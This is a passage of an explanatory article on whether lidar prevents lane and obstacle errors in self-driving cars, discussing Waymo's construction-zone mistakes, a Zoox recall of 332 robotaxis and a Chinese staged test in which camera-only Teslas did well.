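Lidar easily detects a row of cones, and the cars got between the cones without a collision, so they very likely detected them. Either the cars did not recognize that the cones closed the lane, or they gave priority to something else. In the terms used for the example exit, the first is a perception error that more laser points would not fix, and the second is a planning error.

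The Phoenix closures also show the limits of maps. These construction zones were planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have marked them as closed before any car arrived. Waymo says its system continuously updates its maps, but evidently these closures were not in the data the cars used, or the cars did not act on them. Its remedy includes identifying planned zones better in advance, and software that recognises them more reliably, slows down when in doubt and uses remote staff more. According to Gizmodo, Waymo has since returned to freeways throughout its service area, including those with construction.

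Robotaxis from Zoox, a company that Amazon owns, combine cameras, radar and lidar but still had trouble with ordinary lane lines. On 26 August 2025, one made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. It recalled 332 vehicles. No collision had occurred.

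NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes:

- the software wrongly labelled vehicles as double-parked, or failed to label those that were;
- the route changed unexpectedly;
- the vehicle made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

Zoox does not mention an undetected line among the causes. The second cause resembles one possible explanation for exit 217, a late route instruction, and shows that a sudden change of route can make a well-equipped car cross a line.

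Lidar does not guarantee that a car avoids solid objects either. Some of Waymo's earlier recalls followed collisions with chains, gates and poles. A hanging chain returns few laser points, but a pole is easy for lidar to detect, so at least some of those collisions probably happened because the software mishandled good lidar data.

These recalls do not show that lidar is useless, or that Waymo makes lane errors as often as Tesla. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets, so they can find such errors in their own records and have to recall the software when they judge it defective. When a Tesla driver corrects the same error, there is often no public record of it. A fair comparison would need each company's number of wrong paths per exit, which none of them publishes.

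### Tests of cars side by side

In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi closed a stretch of highway and tested more than 30 models on six staged hazards, including roadworks and a crashed vehicle at night. Two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, did best, passing five of the six tests, although many of their rivals had lidar.

The result is good evidence that software can matter more than sensors, since the Teslas had only cameras and several of the hazards were solid objects, which lidar detects well. It is weak evidence about lane errors, because the cars did not have to find or pass an exit. A handful of staged runs is also too few to tell whether a car is reliable or was lucky. And the cars differed in more than their sensors, so we can't tell how the Teslas would have done with lidar, or the others without it.

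The cleanest comparison would keep the car the same and change only the sensors. Tesla could have made it in 2021, when it had cars with radar on the road and was preparing software that ignored the radar. NHTSA has now asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after that change. If Tesla ran them on the same roads with radar on and off, the results would test Musk's claim that removing radar made the cars safer. They would be of little use for explaining errors at worn paint or missed exits, where radar had almost nothing to contribute.
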